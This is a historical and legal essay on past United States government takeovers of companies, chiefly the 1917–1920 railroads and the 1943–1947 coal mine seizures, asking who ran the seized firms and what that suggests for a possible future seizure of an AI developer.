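# Who ran seized companies in past United States government takeovers, and what that suggests for a seized AI developer

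## What the government takes in a takeover, and the cases compared

A government takeover gives public officials the power to decide how a private company runs. Since 1917 the United States government has taken control of railroads, telegraph lines, coal mines, arms factories, a mail-order retailer, chemical makers, an insurer and a car manufacturer. Sometimes the company's own president kept managing the business. In other cases Army officers took charge, another firm ran the plant under contract, or officials appointed new directors or a new chief executive. Someone would also have to manage an AI developer, meaning a company that trains and runs the most capable AI models, if the government took one over. No president has done that, so the older cases are the main evidence on how it might go.

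After a takeover, the government may hold only the company's plants, or it may hold shares, either ones that belonged to an enemy or ones that the company issued in return for rescue money. What it holds determines whom officials can give orders to and who pays when things go badly.

### Plants, enemy shares and rescue shares

In a *seizure*, the government takes temporary control of a business or plant while the owners keep legal title. The president orders a department, the *seizing agency*, to take possession and be responsible for running it. A good example is Harry Truman's April 1952 order for the steel mills, which the U.S. Supreme Court printed with its ruling against him. The Secretary of Commerce could operate the mills himself or through anyone he chose, and he set the terms of employment. Unless he told them otherwise, managers carried on as before, collecting and paying out money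 in their companies' names. The companies' debts and contracts remained in force, and they could keep paying dividends.

On paper, the agency has broad power over managers and can instruct them, overrule them or remove them from the seized plant. In practice, it often designates the company's president as *operating manager*, the person who runs the business for the United States. In one wartime order, President Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let management keep its functions "to the maximum degree possible". By contrast, the Railroad Administration put the railroads under *federal managers* in 1918–1920. These were its own officials, who could hold no post in the railroad company.

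The agency does not acquire the corporation itself. Shareholders still elect the board, and the board still picks the president. This limit mattered at S. A. Woods, a Massachusetts machine company that the Army seized in 1942. Its president and vice president held a controlling interest, so the Army could not expect the board to appoint friendlier managers.

In principle the government has taken the use of the property and owes the owners *just compensation*, the payment that the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property for public use. If it operates the business on its own account, it also takes the gains and losses. The railroad takeover worked roughly this way. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* recounts that the owners received a sum equal to their average net operating income over the three years to June 1917. Under several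 seizure statutes the president fixed the amount, and an owner who thought it too low could take 75 percent at once and sue for the rest. Owners who sued did not always recover all they claimed. The gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which the War Department seized in 1918, ended up with 30 percent of its claim.

In most of the Army's seizures in the 1940s, though, the company ran the plant as the government's agent. When the company used its own funds, it recorded ordinary profits and losses on its own books. Litigation over the coal mines established when the government had to cover a loss. The company remained responsible for debts from before the seizure, whether or not it had used its own funds.

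*Vesting* goes further, because it makes the government an owner. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, officials can transfer enemy-owned property to the United States, including shares in American companies. The Alien Property Custodian then votes the shares. If he holds a majority, he elects the directors, who hire and fire the officers. The company remains a separate legal person with its own contracts and debts. It keeps its earnings until the directors declare a dividend, and the government, like any shareholder, can lose no more than the shares are worth.

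During the Second World War the custodian took effective control of 17 companies in this way, together worth about $195 million by Hanna's account. The government's stake ranged from 35 percent of Rohm & Haas, the maker of Plexiglas, to full ownership of five firms. Many of the companies got a new board majority, and five got a new president. The median holding lasted seven years, far longer than most seizures. Hanna says the companies mostly did well by ordinary financial measures. He is openly sympathetic to public ownership, but his finding matters because officials did change the leadership in these cases.

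The government gets rescue shares in exchange for lending to or investing in a company that is running out of cash. It took shares this way in the insurer AIG in 2008 (nearly 80 percent of the votes) and General Motors in 2009 (about 61 percent of the common stock). The company's board has to agree, though a board facing bankruptcy has little choice. Here too, the government's formal power over managers is its vote as a shareholder. If it has made a loan, it can also withhold the next payment until the chief executive leaves. The government gains or loses with the value of its shares, and it can also lose what it has lent. The company keeps its liabilities unless a bankruptcy court lets it shed them. The government can have others vote its shares. At AIG, three trustees did so through a *voting trust*, an arrangement in which trustees hold and vote shares for someone else's benefit.

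A seizing agency can give orders directly to a plant manager. A government that owns shares normally has to work through directors, who owe duties to the company. Share ownership is therefore slower, but it extends to the whole corporation, including patents, subsidiaries and the choice of chief executive, and it does not depend on an emergency lasting.

Congress has been wary of the quicker instrument. Justice Felix Frankfurter, in his opinion in the steel case, counted at least 16 statutes since 1916 that provided for seizure, every one of them with limits attached. The laws that matter most for the cases below, and one later seizure statute, are:

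- Army Appropriations Act of 1916: possession of transport systems in time of war, through the Secretary of War.
- Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917: vesting of enemy-owned property.
- Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, section 9: possession of plants whose owners refused to give government orders precedence or to fill them.
- War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, section 3: possession of plants and mines needed for the war when a labor dispute interrupted their work.
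- Selective Service Act of 1948: possession of plants whose owners failed to fill priority orders for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, with no expiry date.
- Federal Reserve Act, section 13(3): emergency loans by the Federal Reserve.
- Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008: Treasury money for troubled firms.

### Seizure as a way to end strikes

Between 1941 and 1952, presidents seized plants mainly to keep them open, and rarely to change how they ran. After the United States entered the war, union leaders and employers promised to give up strikes and lockouts and to accept the decisions of the National War Labor Board, whose members represented labor, business and the public. The Board's decisions had no legal force, and according to the Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, seizure served as the way to enforce them. When a company or a union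 defied the Board, the Board sent the case to the president, who could seize the plant and have a department carry out the decision.

Chalmers, Derber and McPherson (1950), in their summary of *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization During World War II*, judged that seizing the few plants where one side held out was essential, because defiance would otherwise have spread. All three had held posts under the Board, so this is an insiders' judgment, and we cannot test what would have happened without the seizures.

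Congress built the same purpose into the *War Labor Disputes Act*, also called the Smith-Connally Act, which it passed over Roosevelt's veto in June 1943. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* traces the bill to some 1,200 strikes between December 1941 and the late summer of 1942. The Act gave a seizing agency little reason to redesign anything, because the agency had to keep the existing terms of employment, which only the Board could change, and return the plant within 60 days after production had recovered. Truman included that deadline in *Executive Order 9593*, his July 1945 order to seize an Oregon plywood plant.

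Government seizure usually changed little inside a company. Frankfurter's table of labor seizures lists the changes in terms of employment at each plant. The usual entries are a wage increase or "maintenance of membership", a rule that union members must stay in the union while the contract runs. Many entries are "None". The government held Cleveland's electric utility for only two days. Even at the retailer Montgomery Ward, where soldiers carried the chairman out of his office in April 1944, Time magazine found executives below the very top still at their desks, supervising work and initialing memos.

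John Ohly, a War Department labor official, stated the aim most bluntly. In late 1943 the Army took over strike-bound tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, which were processing leather for pocketbooks. In a memo that *The Army and Industrial Manpower* reprints, Ohly wrote that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such" but does care that people obey the Board.

Dozens of wartime seizures show that a president can take possession of a factory overnight and get people back to work, usually with the managers' help. But they are weak evidence that officials can change what a company makes, or how carefully it makes it, against the wishes of the people who know how to run it.

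Better evidence for that comes from eight wartime seizures that Frankfurter listed separately because they did not arise from labor disputes. Most were prompted by bad management, late deliveries or excessive costs, but one involved apparent bribery and another a manufacturer that refused the Navy's prices. In all eight, new people came to run or supervise the business. Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker, got new directors and officers, and its majority shareholders put their votes into a trust that favored the new president. The Navy sent its own designees into four other firms and handed a Los Angeles shipyard to a contractor. If the government took over an AI developer because it distrusted the company's security or judgment, these eight would be closer models than the fifty-odd seizures over strikes.

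### How many seizures there were

Frankfurter's tables list 51 seizures over labor disputes between June 1941 and the Allied victory over Japan in August 1945. Eight other seizures bring the wartime total to 59. There were nine more labor seizures by the end of 1946 and another three between 1948 and 1950.

Other counts are close to Frankfurter's but not identical. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman 2020) puts the wartime labor seizures at more than four dozen, which is consistent with his tables. Hanna's list for the Second World War has 64 entries, but it includes four from after V-J Day, and three ships and a small Ohio railroad that Frankfurter left out. An Independent Institute article counts 28 seizures by Truman in labor disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, while Frankfurter's tables show 25. *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman 1967)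 lists 71, but not all are from the Second World War.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as one seizure. Hanna lists 3,300 coal mines on one line and 565 railroads on another, and gives a single machine shop a line of its own. Frankfurter treated seven orders for anthracite mines in 1944 as one seizure but listed Montgomery Ward three times. A figure of "about 60 during the war" is safe, but it is almost no guide to how much of the economy the government held at any moment.

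### The main cases

In the table, "no statute named" means that the president's order relied on the Constitution and the laws in general. A statute may still have applied in some of these cases. For Air Associates, an aircraft-parts company, Frankfurter found that Roosevelt had pointed only to government contracts and government property in the plant, but *The Army and Industrial Manpower* gives the 1940 Selective Training and Service Act as the authority. Roosevelt also named no statute for the first Montgomery Ward seizure, although Waxman and Weitzman recount that his attorney general had advised him that the War Labor Disputes Act covered it.

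| Case | Dates | Legal authority | Official in charge | Day-to-day management | How control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Dec. 1917 – Mar. 1920 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Director General of Railroads | Federal managers, from 1918 | Return to owners under the Transportation Act of 1920 |
| Smith & Wesson | Sept. 1918 – Jan. 1919 | No statute named | Secretary of War | A government-owned operating corporation | Return to owners after the war |
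| Air Associates | Oct. – Dec. 1941 | No statute named | Secretary of War | Army officers, then a new company president | Return to the company after a union contract |
| S. A. Woods | Aug. 1942 – Aug. 1945 | No statute named | Secretary of War | The Murray Company of Texas, under contract | Return to owners after V-J Day |
| General Aniline & Film | 1942 – Mar. 1965 | Trading with the Enemy Act | Alien Property Custodian; later the Attorney General | Company officers under government-chosen directors | Sale of the shares |
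| Coal mines | Several seizures, May 1943 – June 1947 | No statute named at first; then the War Labor Disputes Act | Secretary of the Interior | Company presidents as operating managers | Return to owners, the last in June 1947 |
| Montgomery Ward, Chicago | Apr. – May 1944 | No statute named | Secretary of Commerce | Company executives below the top | Return to the company after a union election |
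| Montgomery Ward, several cities | Dec. 1944 – Oct. 1945 | War Labor Disputes Act; 1940 Selective Training and Service Act | Secretary of War | Army officers, with company supervisors who stayed | Return to the company after the war |
| Steel mills | Apr. – June 1952 | No statute named | Secretary of Commerce | Company presidents as operating managers | Supreme Court ruling |
| AIG | Sept. 2008 – Dec. 2012 | Federal Reserve Act; 2008 Stabilization Act | Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Treasury; three trustees for the voting shares | A new chief executive | Sale of the Treasury's last common shares |
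| General Motors | 2009 – Dec. 2013 | 2008 Stabilization Act | Secretary of the Treasury | A new chief executive under a largely new board | Sale of the Treasury's last shares |

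## Railroads, 1917–1920: company presidents replaced by federal managers

In November 1917, seven months after the United States entered the First World War, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars stood at the East Coast ports while shippers elsewhere were short of 148,000 empty ones, according to the business history magazine Financial History (2024). A committee of executives called the Railroads' War Board had spent most of the year trying to run the lines as one system by agreement. It had no power to compensate a company for losses from giving traffic to a rival, and federal law forbade the companies to pool their business. The board asked the attorney general to promise not to prosecute, but he refused. According to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a recent history, the board and railroad managers in general then asked the government to run the railroads as one large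 system, and few later takeovers began with that much goodwill from managers.

President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railroads at noon on December 28, 1917. He appointed William McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury, as Director General of Railroads, and McAdoo set up the Railroad Administration to run them. For the first five months McAdoo left the company presidents in charge of their lines, then removed all of them from operations at once.

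### The presidents stay on, under orders

Wilson's proclamation allowed McAdoo to work through the companies' boards, officers and employees for as long as he liked. McAdoo did so in General Order No. 1, issued within days. The order, printed in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), let officers and employees continue in their regular duties, reporting to the same people on the same terms. Anyone who wanted to leave had to give the usual notice.

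The order changed the purpose of the work by putting national needs above "any actual or supposed corporate advantage". Railroads had to share terminals, locomotives and cars regardless of who owned them. They had to ignore a shipper's choice of route when another was faster, and could not let their agreements with one another slow the freight. They also had to open through routes that they had avoided because a competitor would get part of the haul.

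In January McAdoo divided the country into three regions and put a serving railroad president in charge of each: A. H. Smith of the New York Central, C. H. Markham of the Illinois Central and R. H. Aishton of the Chicago & North Western. The three men could move locomotives and repair workers from one company to another. McAdoo expected them to send instructions to the company presidents and to persuade those presidents that losing traffic was no longer a reason for a line to refuse a change.

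His letter to the three men, dated February 4, 1918, already shows why he would later change this arrangement. Workers suspected that managers who refused their requests were trying to make government control fail. He thought the public would keep seeing railroad managers as agents of private management, however fair they tried to be. He therefore reserved for himself any decision that substantially affected the public, such as a large cut in passenger service, and any labor claim that raised a major policy question.

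Between late January and early April he also issued orders that narrowed what the companies could do:

- General Order No. 6 barred them from spending operating revenue on lobbying, elections or lawyers who were doing no necessary legal work.
- General Order No. 16 made the president of each company its chief executive for operations, subject to McAdoo, and kept board chairmen out of operations altogether.
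- General Order No. 17 required a separate set of "Federal books" for everything that happened under government control.

By April a railroad president was answering to McAdoo for the trains and to his own board for the company's finances.

### "No man can serve two masters"

On May 20, 1918, McAdoo relieved every railroad president in the country of active management, according to a contemporary news report, *Rail Presidents Removed*. His own announcement followed a day later. A federal manager would run each railroad and report to a regional director, and the company's board would have no authority over the manager.

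McAdoo argued in his May announcement that Congress and the president had made him answerable for the railroads, so he needed his own representative on each one. He accused nobody of disobedience. In September he gave a fuller reason in *Report to the President*, writing that "No man can serve two masters" (McAdoo, 1918). The company presidents were properly concerned with their corporations' interests, while the government was running the lines to win the war and serve the public. He wanted no doubt about which of the two a manager was working for.

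Regional directors, federal managers and general managers had to give up any post as officer or director of a railroad company. Many company officers moved to the Railroad Administration. Those who chose to stay with the companies had no function in government operation, and their job was to protect the stockholders and creditors. Boards of directors lost control of the trains but kept a right to information, and the standard contract between the government and the companies later let them inspect the Director General's books relating to their own property.

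McAdoo wanted federal managers who already knew the employees and the line, so he chose them from each railroad's own operating officers as far as he could. In many cases the railroad's president returned as federal manager. In others McAdoo passed over the president and chose a subordinate. The Princeton economist Dixon (1922) writes in *Railroads and Government* that he did this because the subordinate had been less involved in the company's wider corporate affairs and the Administration felt surer of his loyalty.

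The separation was stricter in its formal terms than in practice. It changed whom a manager reported to and who could dismiss him. McAdoo's wording covered only offices and directorships, so a manager could keep any shares he owned and might still hope to return to his old job.

The officers who stayed with the companies negotiated over the standard contract until late October 1918, and 57 large railroads and terminal companies, including the Southern Railway, never signed it. The Southern had recently invested heavily in its lines, and a payment based on past earnings would have given it nothing for that investment.

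Dixon calls the fight over equipment the most bitter and persistent dispute of the period. In 1918 the Railroad Administration ordered 100,000 freight cars and about 1,900 locomotives, assigned them to particular railroads and charged the companies wartime prices. Some companies objected that they did not need the cars or could not use the type they got. The companies gave in after the government agreed to finance the full purchase price.

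A third dispute, over upkeep, continued after federal control ended. The government had promised to return the railroads in about the condition in which it had received them, but nobody had surveyed the track or counted the supplies at the start. Without that record, the two sides argued about whether to compare the physical state of the lines or only the money spent on them. By July 1921 the government had settled $226 million of these claims for $68 million. Dixon suspects that the companies had inflated the claims for bargaining. Still, the owners had full-time representatives throughout, and the people running the trains did not have to represent both sides.

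### The chain of command

The organization that McAdoo described in September 1918 had five levels:

1. The Director General in Washington, with staff divisions for operation, traffic, labor, finance and purchases, capital spending, and public service and accounting.
2. Seven regional directors.
3. District directors, each over part of a region.
4. Federal managers, each over one large railroad or a group of smaller ones.
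5. General managers over smaller stretches of line, and terminal managers over all the terminals at a major rail center or port.

Smith, Markham and Aishton kept regional posts in the larger organization, though Markham resigned from the Illinois Central and moved to Philadelphia to run the new Allegheny region. N. D. Maher, B. L. Winchell, Hale Holden and B. F. Bush ran the other four regions. McAdoo described all seven as experienced and distinguished railway executives and gave them wide discretion.

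McAdoo drew the regions to suit the traffic, even where that split a company. The Pennsylvania Railroad's lines east of the Ohio River went to Markham and its western lines to Smith. A president of the Pennsylvania would have had little reason to send its freight over the New York Central, but McAdoo wanted fast through freight to take the northern routes and avoid the Pittsburgh district, where traffic had repeatedly jammed.

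Most of the Washington staff came from the railroads too. Robert Lovett, who controlled capital spending, was a railroad official, and Dixon reports that he ruthlessly cut the companies' lists of what they needed. Any project that would add more than $25,000 to a railroad's capital account required approval from Washington. W. S. Carter, who ran the labor division, was a deliberate exception to the pattern. McAdoo had told his regional directors that he wanted "a labor man" on his staff. Dixon, who criticizes much else, gives McAdoo full credit for choosing people of the highest standing and keeping politics out of the appointments.

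McAdoo used a different arrangement for parcels. The four main express companies combined in June 1918 into the American Railway Express Company, which carried express freight as the Director General's agent. It kept its own board and its own president, George C. Taylor. Under the contract, McAdoo controlled rates and service and could veto long-term borrowing. If he thought a salary was too high, the excess did not count as an expense when the government and the company divided the income. He could also have any express employee on the railroads removed by written request. He evidently did not think every useful company needed a federal manager. The express business still lost the government $38 million.

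### Pay, staff and freight cars

McAdoo's September report compared the officers who earned $5,000 a year or more before and after the takeover.

| | Company control | Federal control |
|---|---|---|
| Officers on individual railroads | 2,325 | 1,925 |
| Officers in regional and central administration | none | 136 |
| All officers | 2,325 | 2,061 |
| Their combined salaries | $21,320,187 | $16,705,298 |

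In the text of the report, McAdoo mistakenly claimed a reduction of 400 officers. He left out the 136 people in the regional offices and in Washington, although he included their pay in the salary total. The actual cut was 264 officers, or about 11 percent. The salary bill fell by $4.6 million, or about 22 percent.

The best-paid railroad officers had earned as much as $100,000 a year. Under federal control, regional directors got $40,000 to $50,000, though they had more to run. The December 1918 news item *How Will We Pay McAdoo?* explained that McAdoo drew only his cabinet salary because the law forbade two government salaries. He did not want to cut executive pay much further, arguing that railroads would also need able people after the war and that junior officers had to see that promotion was still worth working for.

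Dixon thought little of the savings McAdoo claimed, because most of the officers whom the government released from operating work stayed on their companies' payrolls, and the industry as a whole spent as much on administration as before. Even the claimed saving was no more than a tenth of one percent of operating expenses. If Dixon is right, separation meant paying two groups of senior executives, one to run the railroads for the government and one to represent the owners. That may well have been worth the expense, but McAdoo presented the arrangement as a saving.

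The freight results are more impressive. McAdoo reported that the eastern lines had about 180,000 loaded cars above the normal number when he took charge, and no excess by September. Part of the jam would have cleared anyway in the spring, because the winter of 1917–1918 was among the coldest in fifty years east of the Mississippi, with two to four times the usual snow in many places.

But the improvement lasted through the heavy traffic of the following fall. In early December 1918 the Railroad Administration had no general embargoes, and it judged conditions better than they had been at that time of year for several years. Financial History reports that the shortage of 148,000 cars became a small surplus within a year, and that the railroads moved more than 6.4 million soldiers with few delays.

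Dixon most emphasizes the permit system, which allowed a shipper to load a car only after showing that the receiver could unload it promptly. Under private management, railroads had accepted freight whenever shippers offered it, and cars piled up at their destinations. The Administration also had railroads share tracks, terminals and repair shops. Baltimore & Ohio passenger trains, for example, began using the Pennsylvania Railroad's station in New York. The Administration cut passenger train mileage by roughly a tenth, mostly by ending duplicate services, yet passenger travel rose 8 percent in 1918.

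Much of this began before McAdoo removed the presidents in May 1918. The first cuts to passenger trains came in January, the rules exempting some freight from embargoes in February, and the Baltimore & Ohio change in April. Company presidents carried out those orders. The cleared yards are therefore good evidence for putting competing railroads under one command, but very little evidence on whether federal managers did better than the presidents would have done. I know of no comparison that isolates the effect of removing the presidents, and one would be hard to make because McAdoo removed them across the whole industry.

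### Wages, rates and the deficit

On May 25, 1918, the same week he removed the presidents, McAdoo ordered a general wage increase. The lowest-paid workers got raises of up to 43 percent, while those already earning $250 a month got none. He also adopted the principle of an eight-hour day, and soon afterward gave shop workers another raise and time and a half for overtime. He expected wages, coal and materials to add $830 million to $960 million to operating costs in 1918.

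To pay for the wage increase, McAdoo raised freight rates by an average of 25 percent and set a minimum passenger fare of 3 cents a mile. But the wage increase applied from January 1, and the new rates only from about July. Dixon attributes the entire 1918 deficit, about $200 million, to that six-month gap.

The government also owed the owners a guaranteed rental of about $945 million a year, regardless of how much the railroads earned. Many people denounced this as too generous, but Dixon thought it fair because the three years used to set it included one poor year and two very good ones.

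In April 1920 the Railroad Administration estimated the loss at $900 million. A year later, with claims for fires, injuries and unfinished contracts added, the estimate had passed $1.2 billion. Congress had also guaranteed the companies' income for six months after they got their lines back, which cost another $668 million. Dixon's total for the whole episode is at least $1.85 billion.

### Hines and the return of the lines

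The law let the government keep the railroads for 21 months after a peace treaty. In December 1918, a month after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress either to extend that to January 1924 or to give the railroads back promptly. He wrote that keeping the 21-month limit was the worst choice. Officers and employees knew that new bosses were coming and would wonder what that meant for them, so he thought it "against human nature" to expect their full attention in the meantime. He also argued that two years was too short to plan and build major improvements, and that the companies would have no reason to cooperate on them.

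His argument also applies to the separation rule. A federal manager had resigned from his company, but he could expect it to regain control of the railroad soon, and perhaps to decide whether to hire him. McAdoo had freed managers from answering to their companies for the time being, but he could not stop them from thinking about who would be in charge next.

Congress did not grant the extension. McAdoo left at the end of 1918, and his deputy, Walker Hines, became Director General. Hines spent 1919 holding the system together while Congress decided how to return it. He restored some passenger trains and let shippers choose their routes again. Congress failed to pass a $750 million appropriation in March, and the money did not arrive until July, so the Administration put off improvements and cut maintenance. Steel and coal strikes followed in the fall. According to the National Archives' *Records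 of the United States Railroad Administration*, the companies took back their lines on March 1, 1920, under the Transportation Act. The government did not repeat this kind of takeover in the Second World War, when the Army seized railroads only briefly in response to labor disputes.

### Who was to blame for the losses

Hines claimed in his final report that federal control had moved wartime traffic that private companies could not have, and that it had cost considerably less than private control would have in the same period. He was judging his own work, and nobody can check the comparison, because the railroads never ran privately under those conditions.

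Cunningham (1921), in *The Railroads under Government Operation*, was more critical of federal operation in 1919. He pointed to extreme standardization of wages, labor disputes that went to Washington and weakened discipline on the lines, and the Administration's final refusal to raise rates again. He also found that upkeep looked adequate when measured in dollars but not in physical units, such as the amount of track work done.

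Dixon blames a large part of the deficit on the labor policy and the reluctance to raise rates. He still calls 1918 a success on the whole, and he doubts that private companies would have done much better after the armistice. They would have faced the same wage demands and rising prices, and would have had to borrow on worse terms and ask a regulator for every rate increase. Financial History calls federal control "reasonably successful" but controversial.

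I find Dixon's view the most convincing. McAdoo and Hines set wages and rates in Washington, and the federal managers had no control over either. A deficit of this size is therefore a fair criticism of the policy at the top, but weak evidence that federal managers ran their railroads badly. Cunningham's complaint about discipline applies more directly to the managers. A federal manager was responsible for a railroad, but his workers knew that he did not have the final say in disputes with them.

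### The telegraph and telephone companies

The government ran the country's telegraph and telephone lines for a year from August 1918 and never imposed a general separation rule on them. Wilson put them under the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, who had no organization of his own that could operate them. Burleson's first order, quoted in Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems*, told officers and employees to continue in their present duties, reporting to the same officers on the same terms. McAdoo had ordered almost exactly the same for the railroads in December 1917, but he dropped that approach after five months, while Burleson largely kept it. Burleson did remove most of the officers of one company, the Postal Telegraph, for what he called interference with government management, and said that all the others had cooperated loyally. Although company officers generally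 stayed in place, the US Supreme Court held in 1921 that the companies had not been the government's operating agents, and that a telegraph company was not liable for a message delivered late through negligence during federal control. Burleson handed operations back in June 1919, though the Post Office kept some control while Congress finished the legislation, according to a news report, *Wire Systems Are in Owners Hands*. Most other countries had nationalized their telephone systems. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, argue that the US government gave up control partly because governments have trouble overseeing an industry whose technology is changing fast and which needs a great deal of new capital.

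## Coal mines, 1943–1947: company presidents kept as operating managers

In 1943, the government took over most of the country's coal mines and kept the company presidents in charge. The Secretary of the Interior gave each president a second title, operating manager for the United States, and mostly left him to run his mines as before. McAdoo had made railroad managers cut ties with their companies so that nobody could doubt whom they worked for. Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary during the seizures of 1943 and 1945, and Julius Krug, who held the post in 1946 and 1947, accepted that people might have this doubt about the mine managers. They wanted coal, the companies already knew how to mine it, and the department could hardly have found its own managers for thousands of mines.

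### From the president's order to the mine

On May 1, 1943, with a national miners' strike threatening, Roosevelt ordered Ickes to take immediate possession of any coal mine where a stoppage had begun or seemed likely. Ickes took most of the nation's mines that day. According to Justice Hugo Black's opinion in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), mine officials had to agree to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property!" The government also appealed to the miners to dig coal as a public duty.

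The judges in the U.S. Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* quote the orders for the next three seizures, in November 1943, April 1945 and May 1946. The procedure was the same each time:

1. The president signed an executive order directing the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of the struck mines and to operate them or arrange for someone else to. The Secretary had to let the existing managers keep their functions "to the maximum degree possible consistent with the aims of this order".
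2. On the same day, the Secretary signed his own order taking possession of each mine.
3. In that order he designated the president of each mining company as operating manager for the United States, "until further notice".
4. He authorized and directed the operating managers to do whatever was necessary to run the mines and to produce, distribute and sell the coal.

The words "until further notice" let the Secretary choose someone else later. Truman's order of May 21, 1946, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*, also let Krug take a company's funds and other assets if he thought it necessary, and work through any public or private person he chose. The order included the War Labor Disputes Act's 60-day deadline for returning the mines.

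A Coal Mines Administration supervised the operating managers. Krug headed it in 1946 but gave his deputy, Vice Admiral Ben Moreell, full authority to act for him. Moreell had created the Navy's construction battalions, according to Navy Medicine. When Moreell retired that September, his own deputy, Captain N. H. Collisson, took over.

Accounts differ on how many mines they had to supervise. Attorney General Clark told the Supreme Court that Krug had taken some 2,200 (*Text of Argument Made by Attorney General Tom C. Clark*, 1947). *Government and Labor* (Brinley, 1967), a history thesis on the 1946–1947 seizure, gives 4,109 in late May 1946, about 3,000 that summer and 2,531 the following April. Brinley's figures fall because some owners signed with the union and got their mines back, but this doesn't explain the gap between his first figure and Clark's.

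### One mine in Tennessee

The Pewee Coal Company leased about 1,465 acres in Campbell County, Tennessee. It began producing coal in January 1941 and lost money every year through 1949, mostly because its equipment was inadequate. The government took possession of its mine four times.

The U.S. Court of Claims found that during the last three seizures, officials told Pewee's president to fly the flag, post a notice of government possession and give the miners some additional benefits. Otherwise, they generally left him free to run the company as he saw fit. The court described this as possession "in a technical sense".

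| Government possession | Pewee's operating loss | Extra costs that the government ordered |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 – Oct. 12, 1943 | $36,128.96 | $2,241.26 |
| Nov. 1, 1943 – June 21, 1944 | $4,365.14 | $1,080.00 |
| Apr. 10 – June 13, 1945 | $3,077.14 | none |
| May 22, 1946 – June 30, 1947 | $64,298.02 | $3,065.48 |

A fire closed the mine for about five months of the last period. Federal directives account for about 6 percent of the losses over all four periods.

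Pewee sued for just compensation. When the government takes a business temporarily, courts usually award what the owner could have charged in rent. Pewee never proved a rental value for the first seizure. The Court of Claims later concluded that nobody would have rented the mine during the other three, because a strike had closed it each time, it needed expensive repairs, and both of Pewee's landlords would have had to consent. The remaining question was who should pay for the losses.

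### How the Supreme Court divided in 1951

The Court of Claims awarded Pewee $2,241.26 for the first seizure, mainly for the cost of raising wages to comply with a National War Labor Board decision. The government appealed, disputing that it had taken the mine. This position was awkward because four years earlier the government had won *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) in the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices had treated miners in seized mines as government employees for the purpose of that case and rejected the union's claim that the government's role was largely "fictional".

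All nine justices agreed that the government had taken Pewee's mine. The Court upheld the award 5–4, but the five justices in the majority did not agree on the reason.

Black, writing for himself and Justices Frankfurter, Douglas and Jackson, reasoned that the government had gone into the mining business and so, like any proprietor, was entitled to the profits and had to bear the losses, unless it had agreed otherwise with the owner. He thought it irrelevant that Pewee might have lost more without the seizure. On this view the government owed the whole $36,128.96, but only the smaller sum was in dispute because Pewee had not appealed.

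Justice Harold Burton and three other justices would have awarded Pewee nothing, because it had not shown that its mine had any rental value or that the government had cost it any money.

Justice Stanley Reed cast the deciding vote in the U.S. Supreme Court and wrote a separate opinion. He distinguished between removing the owners to put their property to a new use and supervising a business that continues to operate. When the government only supervises, he wrote, it should pay only for losses that its own acts caused. The added wages qualified because no law or business need had required Pewee to pay them. Reed feared that Black's rule would be disastrous when the government had to take over a business with a long record of losses, such as certain railroads or coal mines.

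Reed's narrower ground became the rule in practice. The Court of Claims applied it to Pewee's later seizures and counted only the $1,080 and the $3,065.48, though the government argued that it owed neither.

The rule can be hard to apply. One of Reed's examples of a loss the government should bear was that of a business that would not have operated without the government. That could describe Pewee, because the Court of Claims thought the strikes would probably have lasted through each of the later seizures. Still, in practice, a government that leaves a company's president alone pays very little, and it pays more with each costly decision it makes for him.

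### The contract that Krug signed for the owners

The government made its most important decisions about the mines in Washington, and the operating managers had no vote on them.

In March 1946 John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, opened talks on a new national contract by demanding a health and welfare fund. The union wanted to run the fund and had earlier proposed paying for it with a levy of ten cents a ton on coal. The owners offered 18½ cents more an hour and refused to discuss the fund. The miners stopped work on April 1. According to Brinley, a month later only about 200 of 4,200 mines were producing, railroads were cutting service, and cities in the East were dimming their lights.

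Seizing the mines did not end the strike. Six days after Truman's order, only 227 of the 4,109 mines were working. The miners would not work without a contract, no matter who held the mines, and they had taken the same position in 1943. But the seizure put Krug in the owners' place, so he could sign a contract that the owners had rejected.

Krug met both sides, and on May 29 he and Lewis signed the Krug-Lewis agreement. Because it changed the terms of employment, it needed approval from President Truman and the National Wage Stabilization Board, which had replaced the National War Labor Board. Clark told the Supreme Court that both approved it on May 31. Federal price controllers let the companies charge about 40 cents more per ton to help cover the cost.

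The agreement raised wages substantially and created a welfare and retirement fund, for which the companies paid five cents a ton. It also provided for a federal mine safety code, which took effect on July 29. Rear Admiral Joel Boone led a survey of medical care, housing and sanitation in the coal towns. All the agreement's terms applied only while the government held the mines.

The trade journal Coal Age reported that the owners were "deeply dismayed". They could recover their mines by signing a contract with the union on the same terms, but few did. Most held out over the safety rules and the union's wish to organize foremen. To get coal mined, Krug had made concessions that the owners would have to accept or fight to remove later. The concessions also gave Lewis a reason not to hurry, because the union already had a good contract and could wait for the owners to offer a better one.

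### Owners who refused the terms

Jones & Laughlin, a steel company with four coal mines in Pennsylvania, refused to deal with its foremen's union. The union belonged to the United Mine Workers, which also represented the men they supervised. The foremen had voted for the union by 115 to 23 in April 1946, and the National Labor Relations Board certified the result in late May.

The Coal Mines Administration itself recognized the union. It signed an agreement covering the period of government possession and had the wage board and Truman approve the new terms. Jones & Laughlin went to court to stop it. In *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. United Mine Workers* (1946), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government. The court reasoned that an owner could recognize any union it liked, so the government could do the same while operating the mine.

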